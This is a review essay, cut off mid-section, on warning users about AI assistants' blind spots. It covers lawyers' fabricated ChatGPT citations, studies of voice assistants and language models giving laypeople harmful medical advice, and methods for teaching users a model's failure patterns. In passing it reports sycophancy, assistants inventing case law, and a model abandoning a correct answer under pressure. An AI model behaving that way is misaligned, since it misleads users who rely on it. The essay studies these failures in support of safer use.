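# Telling users what AI assistants cannot do reliably, and why they may still miss the errors

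## What users can be told about an assistant's limits, and what must happen for it to help

An AI assistant is a system, such as ChatGPT, that people ask for information, advice or work in ordinary language. Assistants answer most requests fluently but get some of them wrong. A *blind spot* is a kind of request that an assistant often gets wrong without showing it. The companies that make assistants, the employers that provide them, regulators and teachers try to limit the damage through *disclosure*, which means telling users what an assistant does badly or how often it errs. For disclosure to help, people who have heard of a weakness must be able to anticipate the errors, and must still catch them when a conversation or a piece of work has most of their attention.

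A correct warning can fail to prevent errors, as a court case in Alabama shows. In June 2023 the law firm Butler Snow emailed all its lawyers that the output of a language model, the kind of software behind an assistant, "can appear perfectly researched and logical while in fact it is wholly inaccurate". The email required them to get written permission to use the technology for research and to check the results fully by traditional methods. In May 2025 one of the firm's partners was revising two motions for the defence in a prisoner's lawsuit. He asked ChatGPT for case law to support one argument in each and added the citations it returned without looking any of them up in a legal database. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), he told the judge that he had known about the firm's limits on such use and had not followed them.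 Five citations were false. One named a case that does not exist. Another cited *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* as a 2021 ruling on depositions, but the only case of that name the judge could find was a traffic matter from 1939.

The email had described this failure. A check would have exposed it, since the judge searched for the citations and found nothing. The partner sent his changes to one of the motions at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. The colleague who had drafted it read the changes for grammar and typing errors. A second partner scanned the document and approved it within about fifteen minutes. The prisoner's lawyers found the false citations.

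The same thing can happen even with stronger instruction. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to a federal court that it had filed a document containing AI errors. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm said its lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to AI tools. The modules include repeated warnings about invented case citations and the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Here too, opposing lawyers identified some of the errors, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Neither case shows how often disclosure fails, because a lawyer who remembers the warning and looks up the citation never appears in a sanctions order.

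### Forms of disclosure

The vaguest form is the *general warning*, a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" that doesn't specify where errors are possible. A *statement of limits* names the tasks that an assistant does or does not perform reliably. A maker might state that its assistant summarises a supplied document well but should not supply legal citations. A *failure pattern* is a describable group of inputs on which a model errs more often than on others. It can be much narrower than a task. For example, an assistant might cite famous appeal rulings correctly but make mistakes with obscure rulings of lower courts. *AI literacy training* is instruction in how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output. Sullivan & Cromwell's modules are an example. An *answer-level signal* is a cue attached to one answer, such as stated uncertainty, a source or a highlighted doubtful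 passage.

These forms differ in timing as well as precision. Users receive training or a statement of limits before the question comes up, sometimes long before, whereas an answer-level signal arrives with the answer. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, makes a related distinction for computer security. She uses "warning" only for a communication that alerts people to act immediately against a hazard, and "notice" for one that informs them about the characteristics of a thing. By that standard, the general warning under a chat window is a notice, because it appears whether the answer above it is right or wrong.

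### Reliance and its failures

Anything a user learns from a disclosure becomes part of their *mental model*, a working idea of what the system can do and when it fails. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about fifty papers on generative AI, reports that users form these models early and that the effects last. A disclosure that reaches someone after months of daily use therefore has to replace a model they already have.

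*Overreliance* means accepting output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that it is a behavior, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts insecure code from an assistant has overrelied on it, even if she generally distrusts assistants. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct output, and *appropriate reliance* means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. A user who rejects everything never overrelies, but also gets nothing from the assistant.

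These definitions classify each decision by its outcome, which can seem unfair. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time at a task gets help from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, the definition counts this as overreliance. The alternative is to grade the strategy by whether the user relied on the system where it could be expected to do better than the user. Disclosure acts on users' expectations, so it can directly change their strategy. But harm comes from outcomes, and most studies grade those.

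Much overreliance comes from two habits. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. These habits can lead to a *commission error*, which is following wrong automated advice, as the Alabama partner did, or an *omission error*, which is missing a problem because the system did not report it. The partner would have made an omission error if he had asked ChatGPT to list the weak points of a finished motion and then filed the motion because the list did not mention the false citations. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent by disclosure, because the user has no false statement to doubt.

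### From disclosure to a caught error

A disclosure made in advance can stop an error only if the user notices the message, understands it, remembers it, recognises that it applies to the present request, doubts the answer, and checks it. The check must then succeed. If nine in ten of the users who reached each of these seven steps got through it, fewer than half would get through all seven (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48).

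The early steps come from the research on warnings on which Cranor built her framework. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) follows a message from its source through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and treats every stage as a possible bottleneck. Cranor cautions that the order is not strict and that people skip or repeat steps. A user may also catch an error without any disclosure, because the answer contradicts something she knows.

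Noticing a message means turning to it and staying with it long enough to take it in. People become less likely to do this through *habituation*, in which a stimulus has less effect as they get used to it. A line of small print under every answer is about as prone to this as a message can be.

Cranor distinguishes understanding a message from learning what to do about it. A user who easily understands that an AI makes mistakes may still not know which sentence to check, or what to check it against. Butler Snow's email did better on this point because it included the remedy.

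Then the user has to remember. Nearly two years passed between that email and the motions.

Remembering a limit is a separate step from recognising when it applies. A person may be able to recite a limit when asked but fail to connect it with the question she is typing, because she is thinking about the motion and not the tool. Cranor calls this second step knowledge transfer, and holds that it depends partly on how closely the examples in the user's training resemble the situation at hand. She also points out that when a system automatically shows a warning at the moment of hazard, the user no longer has to work out whether the warning applies. A signal attached to individual answers could spare users both steps, provided that the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

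*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with plausible but false AI answers, provides the most useful terms for the last three steps. *Skepticism* is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. *Verification* is checking it against one or more other sources, so asking the assistant itself does not count. Passi and colleagues give a reason: a model that has correctly located the Taj Mahal may, when asked "Are you sure?", apologise and say it is in Australia. *Reliance* is whether the response affects the user's decision.

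Blanchard and colleagues further divide verification into attempted and successful. The Alabama citations show why. One of them cited *United States v. Baker*, with a volume and page number and the year 2013. There is a real case with that name and year, but it has a different number and concerns a criminal sentence, not discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial). A hurried lawyer who searched only for the name would have found the real case and might have stopped there, attempting verification but missing the error.

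Users' skepticism can be *output-based* or *category-based*. It is output-based when something in the answer prompts it, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what the user already knows. It is category-based when it comes from knowing that a type of content, such as citations or figures, is error-prone or high-stakes. Statements about an assistant's limits and failure patterns encourage category-based skepticism, so they can lead users to doubt an answer in which nothing looks wrong.

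Distinguishing skepticism, verification and reliance matters when interpreting evidence, because users may accept a wrong answer for different reasons. A user may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but had no time to check, or may have checked it without finding the error. Better disclosure might fix the first problem, but the others require more time or better sources. Most of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measure reliance, so readers have to infer whether users doubted or checked the answers. Similarly, the Alabama court record shows that the partner did not verify, but not whether he had any doubts.

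### More doubt and better-aimed doubt

An invented example shows what different disclosures could achieve. A user receives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. With no particular guidance, she checks 10 answers at random and catches 1 error on average.

A general warning then makes her more careful, so she checks 30 answers, still at random. She catches 3 errors on average, three times as many as before, but she also does three times the work. Each check is no more likely to find an error.

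Suppose instead that she learns of a failure pattern that covers 20 of the answers, including 6 of the 10 errors. She checks those 20 and catches all 6, which is twice as many errors as she caught with the general warning, for two thirds of the checking.

| What the user does | Answers checked | Errors caught on average | Errors caught per 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at random, without guidance | 10 | 1 | 1 |
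| Checks at random after a general warning | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Checks everything the failure pattern covers | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Knows the pattern but is busy and makes half of those checks | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The average number of errors a user catches equals the number of checks, times the share of errors among the answers checked, times the share of checks that succeed. A general warning can raise only the number of checks. Knowing a failure pattern raises the share of errors among the answers checked, by an amount that depends on how concentrated the errors are. If the pattern had covered 60 answers and the same 6 errors, checking answers within it would have been no better than checking at random.

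Even a user who has learned the pattern of errors perfectly needs time to check for them. If she is busy and makes only 10 of the 20 checks, the number of errors she can expect to catch falls from 6 to 3. Those 10 targeted checks should still catch as many errors as the 30 random ones, so knowing where to check is more valuable when time is short.

Using the pattern also has drawbacks. She may now regard the 80 answers outside it as safe, although 4 of them are wrong. If she saves time by rejecting all 20 answers inside it unchecked, she avoids the same 6 errors but also throws away 14 correct answers, which is under-reliance.

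### Why an assistant is hard to describe

Users can direct their doubt at likely errors only if somebody has found the pattern in those errors and described it. This is manageable for a single-purpose tool. The maker of a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious can test it on photographs with known diagnoses, count the mistakes, and publish the error rate. Every later use will be roughly similar to those tests.

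An assistant accepts almost any request, and nobody can list all the requests in advance. Its average score on a set of test questions is little guide to how well it will handle a motion in an Alabama prison case. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test of language models, could mean to an ordinary user. They also warn that accepting such a wide range of requests can create an illusion of universal competence. An assistant that has just planned a holiday well gives no hint that it may do worse at case law, and people's own guesses about what a model can do are a poor substitute for a description of its abilities.

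Wrong answers also read like right ones. A database search for a case that does not exist returns nothing, so the user can see there is a problem, but ChatGPT returned citations for such cases. Blanchard and colleagues note that true and false answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, which gives users little basis for doubting an answer from the output alone. According to Passi and colleagues, users also tend to treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, so the qualities that make an assistant pleasant to use also lead users to trust its answers more.

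Even a well-studied weakness is hard to describe in a simple sentence. The same question can produce different answers on different occasions, so a known failure may occur only some of the time. An answer may also be only partly wrong, as when it attaches an invented ruling to a real case name. The user's wording matters too, because assistants are prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes the answer less accurate. A lawyer who asks for cases that support his argument is asking a riskier question than one who asks what the cases hold. The description may also become outdated when the maker changes the model, and users can adjust their expectations only if somebody tells them about the change.

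As models improve, they make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining ones to be harder to find, because a more capable system's output is more convincing when it is wrong. In the invented example, if only 2 answers in 100 were wrong, a user who checked 10 at random from each batch of 100 would catch, on average, one error in every five batches. Nearly all her checks would confirm that the assistant was right, and she could easily conclude that checking was a waste of time.

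## Members of the public asking assistants for medical advice

A person with a headache and three prescriptions can't check an assistant's advice as quickly as a lawyer can look up a citation, and may not know which details to give the assistant. Two research groups have recorded, question by question, how laypeople use assistants to make medical decisions. One group studied the voice assistants of 2018, and the other studied language models.

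### Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 adults ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems in a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston. Siri ran on a tablet and could show web pages, while the other two answered only by voice. The researchers introduced all three only as "conversational systems", demonstrated each with a question about the weather, and gave participants five minutes to practise with a health question of their own. They did not tell participants what the assistants could or could not do.

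Each participant then worked through two medication problems and one emergency with each assistant. In one problem, the participant has a headache and wants to know what to take, but is allergic to nuts, has asthma and takes a blood thinner. The researchers wrote the problems so that a good answer had to combine several facts and a bad one could do harm. Participants read the description, gave it back, and kept only a card with the medical terms. They could question the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes before saying what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could follow from each decision, from none to death.

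The researchers obtained complete data for 394 tasks. Participants gave up or ran out of time in 226 of them and named an action in the other 168. (In one place in the paper's text, 266 appears instead of 226, but the 226 in its table fits the total.) Of the actions, 49 (29%) could have caused some harm, including 27 (16% of the 168) that could have caused death. These figures are not estimates of how often voice assistants hurt people, because the researchers assumed the worst outcome each time and acknowledge that they wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities.

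The three assistants failed in different ways. Alexa got participants to a decision in only 11 of 136 tasks, and 2 of those decisions were potentially harmful. Siri got them to a decision in 100 of 129 tasks, with 27 potentially harmful, and Google Assistant in 57 of 129, with 20 potentially harmful. Siri led to more potentially harmful decisions than Google Assistant, but they made up a smaller share of its total (27% against 35%). Alexa led to few because its failures were so obvious. When participants rated how likely they would be to follow each assistant's recommendations on a seven-point scale, the median was 2 for Alexa, 4 for Google Assistant and 6 for Siri.

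Participants had sensible reasons for preferring Siri. It displayed the words it had recognised, so they could spot mistakes, and it offered several websites to choose from. Both features make checking easier, but they did not prevent the 27 harmful decisions.

### How people reached harmful decisions

The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. They held the assistant alone responsible for 13, the user alone for 20, and both for 11.

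| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Complete question, incorrect answer | 6 |
| Complete question, partial answer | 7 |
| Complete question failed; user dropped details when retrying and got a partial answer | 4 |
| Complete question, misleading answer with a warning, which the user ignored | 2 |
| Complete question, correct answer too long to take in by ear | 1 |
| Complete question, correct answer, which the user misinterpreted | 4 |
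| User left out details and got a partial answer | 9 |
| User left out details and got an incorrect answer | 3 |
| User split the problem into partial questions and got a correct answer to each | 4 |
| Other, including misunderstood tasks and mishandled emergencies | 4 |

In 25 of the 44 cases, the user acted on partial information. Often nothing the assistant said was false. One participant had to find out whether ginseng was safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. The participant asked Alexa to define ginseng and then Coumadin, and got both definitions. Alexa did not answer a further question about ginseng and the FDA, the American drug regulator. The participant concluded that ginseng was probably safe. A warning that the assistant can make mistakes would have helped little, because the definitions were correct. The participant needed to know that they did not show whether ginseng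 and Coumadin interact.

Users dropped details after a failed attempt in only four cases, but these cases show how a user can catch an error and still come to harm. In one emergency task, an elderly man suddenly grabs his chest and falls down in front of the participant's house. The participant told Siri about a man who held his chest and fell, which included the most important detail. Siri's speech recognition turned this into nonsense containing the words "Watertown" and "Jensen", and Siri searched the web for that.

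The participant then tried a shorter question, asking what to do if a guy falls down. This time Siri recognised the words and displayed web pages about falls. After reading them, the participant proposed to talk to the man, keep him still, press a clean rag on any bleeding and get down to his level. This plan is reasonable for a fall, but the man may have been having a heart attack, and the participant did not propose calling an ambulance. The clinicians rated the potential harm as death.

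Siri's first response was so obviously wrong that the participant did not act on it. The participant then shortened the question, as people naturally do when a machine mishears them, and left out any mention of the man's chest. This omission led to the harm, because the second response looked fine and gave no sign that it addressed a different problem. The participant had mentioned the chest moments before, so forgetting the task description cannot explain the omission. Forgetting may explain some of the other omissions, because participants had to remember conditions and prescriptions that a real patient would know.

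Users could also mistake an unrelated response for an answer. One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that it was fine to drink until 10.

In the two cases of an ignored warning, the participant asked Siri a complete question, and Siri returned misleading information with a warning. The clinicians rated the worst potential harm as severe but not fatal. These cases are the closest the study comes to testing disclosure, but they don't show how often warnings fail, because the researchers analysed only decisions that could have caused harm. A participant who heeded a warning and decided safely would not be among the 44.

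### The argument for constrained input

The 2018 paper concludes that assistants for patients should not accept free questions and answer them directly. The argument has four premises:

- Laypeople cannot know the full capabilities of an assistant, either in medicine or in conversation.
- Advertising an assistant as an expert in one medical field does not keep its users within that field, especially in an emergency.
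- Users can easily exceed an assistant's grasp of language, whatever the subject.
- Advertised expertise may make people more likely to trust the assistant on questions outside that expertise.

Bickmore and his 2018 co-authors conclude from these that a system should either constrain what patients can enter or confirm what it has understood before recommending anything. If patients choose from a menu, the maker can test every path through the conversation in advance. The menu also shows patients what the system can safely handle, so they don't have to remember its limits. Bickmore and his co-authors make an exception for systems used by clinicians, because they assume clinicians can validate the results.

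The transcripts support the premise about language well. Users exceeded the assistants' abilities with ordinary sentences, and often did not realise it.

The evidence that laypeople *cannot* know an assistant's capabilities is much weaker. The participants clearly did not know them, and many assumed that the assistants could follow a conversation from one sentence to the next, which the assistants could barely do. But the researchers had deliberately told participants nothing about the assistants' capabilities, so the study cannot show that informing them would have failed. If the participant in the emergency task had heard that Siri treats each question as new, the second question might have mentioned the man's chest. Prior experience with such assistants had no significant relation to success, which suggests that ordinary use does not teach people the limits, though only eight participants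 were regular users.

The premise also refers to *full* capabilities, but a user may not need to know all of them. For example, someone taking a blood thinner could avoid the ginseng error by knowing one fact about Alexa.

Users can obviously stray outside an assistant's advertised field, because nothing stops a person from asking a heart app about a rash. But the study has no evidence for the claim that advertising raises trust outside the field, because participants never heard any of the assistants described as a medical expert. The study also didn't test the recommended alternative, a system with constrained input.

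### A spoken disclaimer

In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary tested a spoken disclaimer and a simple form of confirmation. For the confirmation, the assistant repeats the question before answering so that users can hear whether it understood them.

The 32 participants each talked to four simulated assistants with different names and voices. The participant read a question aloud from a script, and a researcher triggered a prepared reply. Every reply used advice that a real assistant had given in the 2018 study and that clinicians had judged harmful in the circumstances. For example, a participant who had just mentioned taking a blood thinner heard a list of painkillers that included aspirin.

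Each participant heard a correct paraphrase of the question in two conversations and a garbled one ("you're taking a blood planning") in the other two. Half of the replies of each kind ended with a disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". After each conversation, participants said what they would do.

This produced 128 trials. Participants decided to contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it. The disclaimer therefore raised the share from 6% to 30%, a large effect for one sentence. In the other 45 trials with the disclaimer, participants decided on something else.

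Across all the trials, participants chose to follow the harmful advice in 54, to look for more information in 43, and to do nothing in 8. The paper breaks down the 54 trials by type of paraphrase but not by whether there was a disclaimer, so it is unclear how many of the people who chose to see a doctor because of the disclaimer would otherwise have followed the harmful advice, and how many would have looked for more information.

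Participants followed the harmful advice in 33 of the 64 trials with a correct paraphrase, compared with 21 of the 64 with a garbled one. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 3.1 with a P value of .04, but the usual two-sided test would give a P value of about .08. The interviews are consistent with this difference. One participant said of an assistant that had repeated the question correctly, "The trust comes right there." A correct paraphrase is good evidence that an assistant has understood the question but not that its answer is right, and every answer in this experiment was harmful.

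This is a problem for the 2018 recommendation to confirm the input. Confirmation protects users when the assistant has misunderstood them, but it makes them more likely to follow wrong advice when the assistant has understood them. As assistants get better at understanding language, users will be in the second situation more often.

Some participants thought the disclaimer was responsible, and one said it made the device seem more credible because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another found the advice itself more credible without it. One called it "stating the obvious", since nobody would mistake the assistant for a doctor, and another thought the company was covering itself. Some found spoken answers harder to follow with the extra sentence. Participants also said that if they heard the disclaimer in every conversation, they would stop taking it seriously and stop using the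 assistant.

The experiment could not test that prediction. Each participant heard the disclaimer twice in a single session, and Bickmore and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only first impressions, before participants could get used to it. The experiment also recorded only what participants said they intended to do. Those who planned to contact a professional rated themselves somewhat less likely to follow through than those who planned to look for more information (6.2 against 6.8 on a seven-point scale).

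The experiment also tested only harmful advice, so it could not show what harm the disclaimer does when the advice is good. The same wording after a correct answer might have sent just as many people to a doctor unnecessarily. The authors recommend using such warnings sparingly, only when the user is seeking medical advice to act on, and they acknowledge that recognising those requests is difficult. For systems built mainly to give medical advice, they repeat that free input should not be allowed. They also reject descriptions of appropriate use as a solution, because no description can cover every possible conversation. That objection rules out a description that guarantees safety, but one that covered only the most common dangerous mistakes could still prevent some of them.

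Few people seem to check a chatbot's health advice outside the laboratory. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked the information, and 30 had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites. People may be wary of acting on a chatbot's advice but no more inclined to verify it, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on the recollections of 63 people.

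### Language models and their users

The voice assistants in these experiments, now obsolete, matched a sentence to a web page or a small application and kept almost no track of what the user had said before. An assistant based on a language model can take in a paragraph of symptoms and refer back to it ten messages later. If the 2018 harms came mainly from poor language understanding, they should largely have disappeared.

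Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. For each one, they unanimously chose the right course of action from five options: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

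The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Participants could see the questions throughout, and those assigned a model could send it as many messages as they wanted. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person.

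The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models, without a participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

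Participants using the models did far worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing an action but worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user with the symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. This resembles the most common error in the 2018 study, although the newer system could have used the missing details.

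Participants also left out many of the relevant conditions that the models mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants listed one in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were right. If participants had chosen at random from the models' suggestions, they would have done almost as well.

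The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some users corrected the conversation after a misunderstanding, so laypeople can catch some errors without help. Others judged the advice by how it sounded, including one participant who explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

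In the best-known example from the study, two people described the brain bleed to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. In the Reuters account carried by Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the user who reported the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who reported a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room. The adjective was not the only difference, though the account makes it sound decisive. Bean and colleagues note that only the user who got the correct advice had said the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of this kind of bleed. The other user left this out without knowing that it mattered, and the model gave reassuring advice without establishing whether the onset was sudden.

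The study did not test disclosure. Blanchard and colleagues list it in their table of experiments as one in which the researchers varied no warning or other cue. Its results are still relevant to what a useful disclosure would need to include. Many of these participants under-relied on the assistant, leaving out a correct suggestion it had given them. A general warning could have made that worse by adding to their doubts. A more useful message would tell people what to report, such as when the pain started, where it is and which medicines they take, and help them choose among the conditions the assistant suggests.

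The results also show how a maker could mislead people with an accurate statement. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, identifying a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores per scenario showed no relation to real people's scores on that measure. A maker who published results from either kind of test would be telling users how well the model performs without real people using it.

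The participants had little chance to discover the problem themselves. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing what to do and worse at identifying the conditions. People who ask about their own symptoms might behave differently because they know their history and have more at stake, but they may also be frightened or in pain.

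Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models have since changed. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing the company's internal data, said its current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the study, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Better medical knowledge alone would not close the gap in naming conditions, because the 2024 models already named a relevant one in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. The models would have to get better at prompting users for details they leave out.

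More recent tests suggest that assistants still struggle when patients leave out information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) measures how well 11 models advise patients on the level of care they need. Accuracy was 66.9% when patients had supplied enough information and 33.5% when they had not. The comparison is descriptive, so other differences between the cases may account for part of the gap. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests usually begin with a case that somebody has already put into words, and so skip the stage at which patients describe their problem.

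### Letting the system ask the questions

Constrained input would address this weakness, because a system that asks every patient with a headache whether it came on suddenly does not depend on the patient knowing that this matters. Apps that assess symptoms through a structured series of questions have existed for years. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared one of them, Ada, with ChatGPT in a randomized trial with 600 laypeople in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from one of the two systems and chose again.

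With Ada's advice, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, it hardly changed (54.8% before, 54.2% after). Ada's advantage came mainly from cases where self-care was enough. Participants recognised 13.1% of these before seeing Ada's advice and 36.9% after. ChatGPT's advice reduced the figure from 16.3% to 8.1%, so it made people more cautious when they didn't need to be.

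This trial is weaker support for constrained input than it may appear, because the researchers entered the symptoms into both systems themselves and showed participants only the resulting advice. It therefore compares two sources of advice, and does not test whether a menu of questions stops patients from leaving things out. Ada was also one of the best apps available. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found accuracies ranging from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom apps, compared with 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople on their own. Constraining the input makes it possible to validate a system thoroughly, but does not guarantee that its maker has done so.

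In one encouraging result from the German trial, participants who had chosen correctly and then saw wrong advice usually kept their correct answer (21 of 29 cases with Ada and 22 of 36 with ChatGPT). Everyone had to decide before seeing any advice, which may have helped them resist it, but the trial can't confirm this because no group saw the advice first. The same attachment to a first opinion also worked against participants when the advice was correct. Of the 170 people who started out wrong and then got correct advice from Ada, only 63 switched to the right answer.

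An assistant can also combine free conversation with a fixed set of steps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. It compared a minimally instructed chatbot with two assistants that led users through predefined steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better matched to each patient's health context, and about equally safe. Users of the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Errors matter less in this task because users then see a doctor, who can still correct what the assistant got wrong. The trial did not measure whether users noticed errors themselves.

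## Teaching people the patterns in a model's errors

The spoken disclaimer in Bickmore's 2021 experiment cast doubt on all the advice equally, so it could not help people tell harmful advice from good. A more ambitious approach is to identify a model's failure patterns, describe each in a sentence, and teach people the descriptions.

The experiments on this approach test disclosure under the conditions most likely to make it work. The researchers know the right answer to every question, so they can measure exactly where the model errs. Participants learn about its weaknesses minutes before they need the information, or see them on the screen as they work, and have no other tasks to attend to. If teaching failed under these conditions, it would be unlikely to help a lawyer revising a motion late at night.

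### How to find and teach a failure pattern

Researchers run the model on test questions whose answers they know and mark each response right or wrong. They then group similar questions. The simplest way is to use existing labels, such as school subjects. Without labels, software can turn each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that questions with similar content get similar numbers. If those numbers serve as coordinates, a group is a neighbourhood, made up of a central point and all the questions within some distance of it.

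The next step is to decide which groups deserve a lesson. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures:

- *Coverage* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of wrong answers in the whole test.
- The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right answers in the group.

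The lesson will rarely matter if coverage is low, and it will mostly raise false alarms if the error ratio is low, because the model is then usually right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three is wrong. They add that in medical diagnosis a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, might justify a warning.

Suppose a homework assistant answers 400 test questions and gets 80 wrong.

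| Group | Questions | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 60 | 30 | 37.5% | 1.00 |
| Unit conversions | 90 | 18 | 22.5% | 0.25 |
| Roman numerals | 4 | 3 | 3.8% | 3.00 |
| History and languages | 246 | 29 | 36.3% | 0.13 |

Only fractions meet both the minimum error ratio of 0.5 and the minimum coverage of 10%. Unit conversions account for 18 errors, but the assistant gets 20% of conversions wrong, the same as its error rate on the whole test, so checking them is no better than checking answers at random. Roman numerals have a very high error ratio but rarely come up, and the four questions that involve them are too few to establish a pattern.

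The wording of the lesson matters too. If the lesson covered "questions with numbers" instead of fractions, it would include 154 questions and 51 errors. A pupil would then find an error in only a third of checks, instead of half.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automate both the grouping and the wording. Their software first collects data on how people answer alone and when they rely on the AI. It then looks for groups of similar cases where people would gain most by relying on the AI either less or more, so a group of errors that people already catch does not need a lesson.

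To describe a neighbourhood, the software gives a language model 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside and asks for a short summary. It then finds the outside example that fits the summary best and the inside example that fits it worst, and asks the model for a better summary. In one illustration, the neighbourhood consisted of night-time pictures of highways with no cars. The first summary left out the absence of cars, because the picture captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two rounds of counterexamples, including a busy city street, the summary described an "uncongested highway".

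Each group becomes one lesson. The learner tries an example while seeing the AI's answer, then finds out whether she and the AI were right. Next she reads the description of the group, the accuracy of the AI and of other people on it, and advice on whether to use the AI there. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, see descriptions of a model's behavior as a way to work with an imperfect model until it can be fixed. They argue that removing one failure often causes others, and that the extra training data needed for a fix can be expensive or hard to find.

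### Descriptions on the screen

Cabrera and colleagues showed each description next to the items it applied to, so participants did not have to remember it or work out when it was relevant. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with the descriptions.

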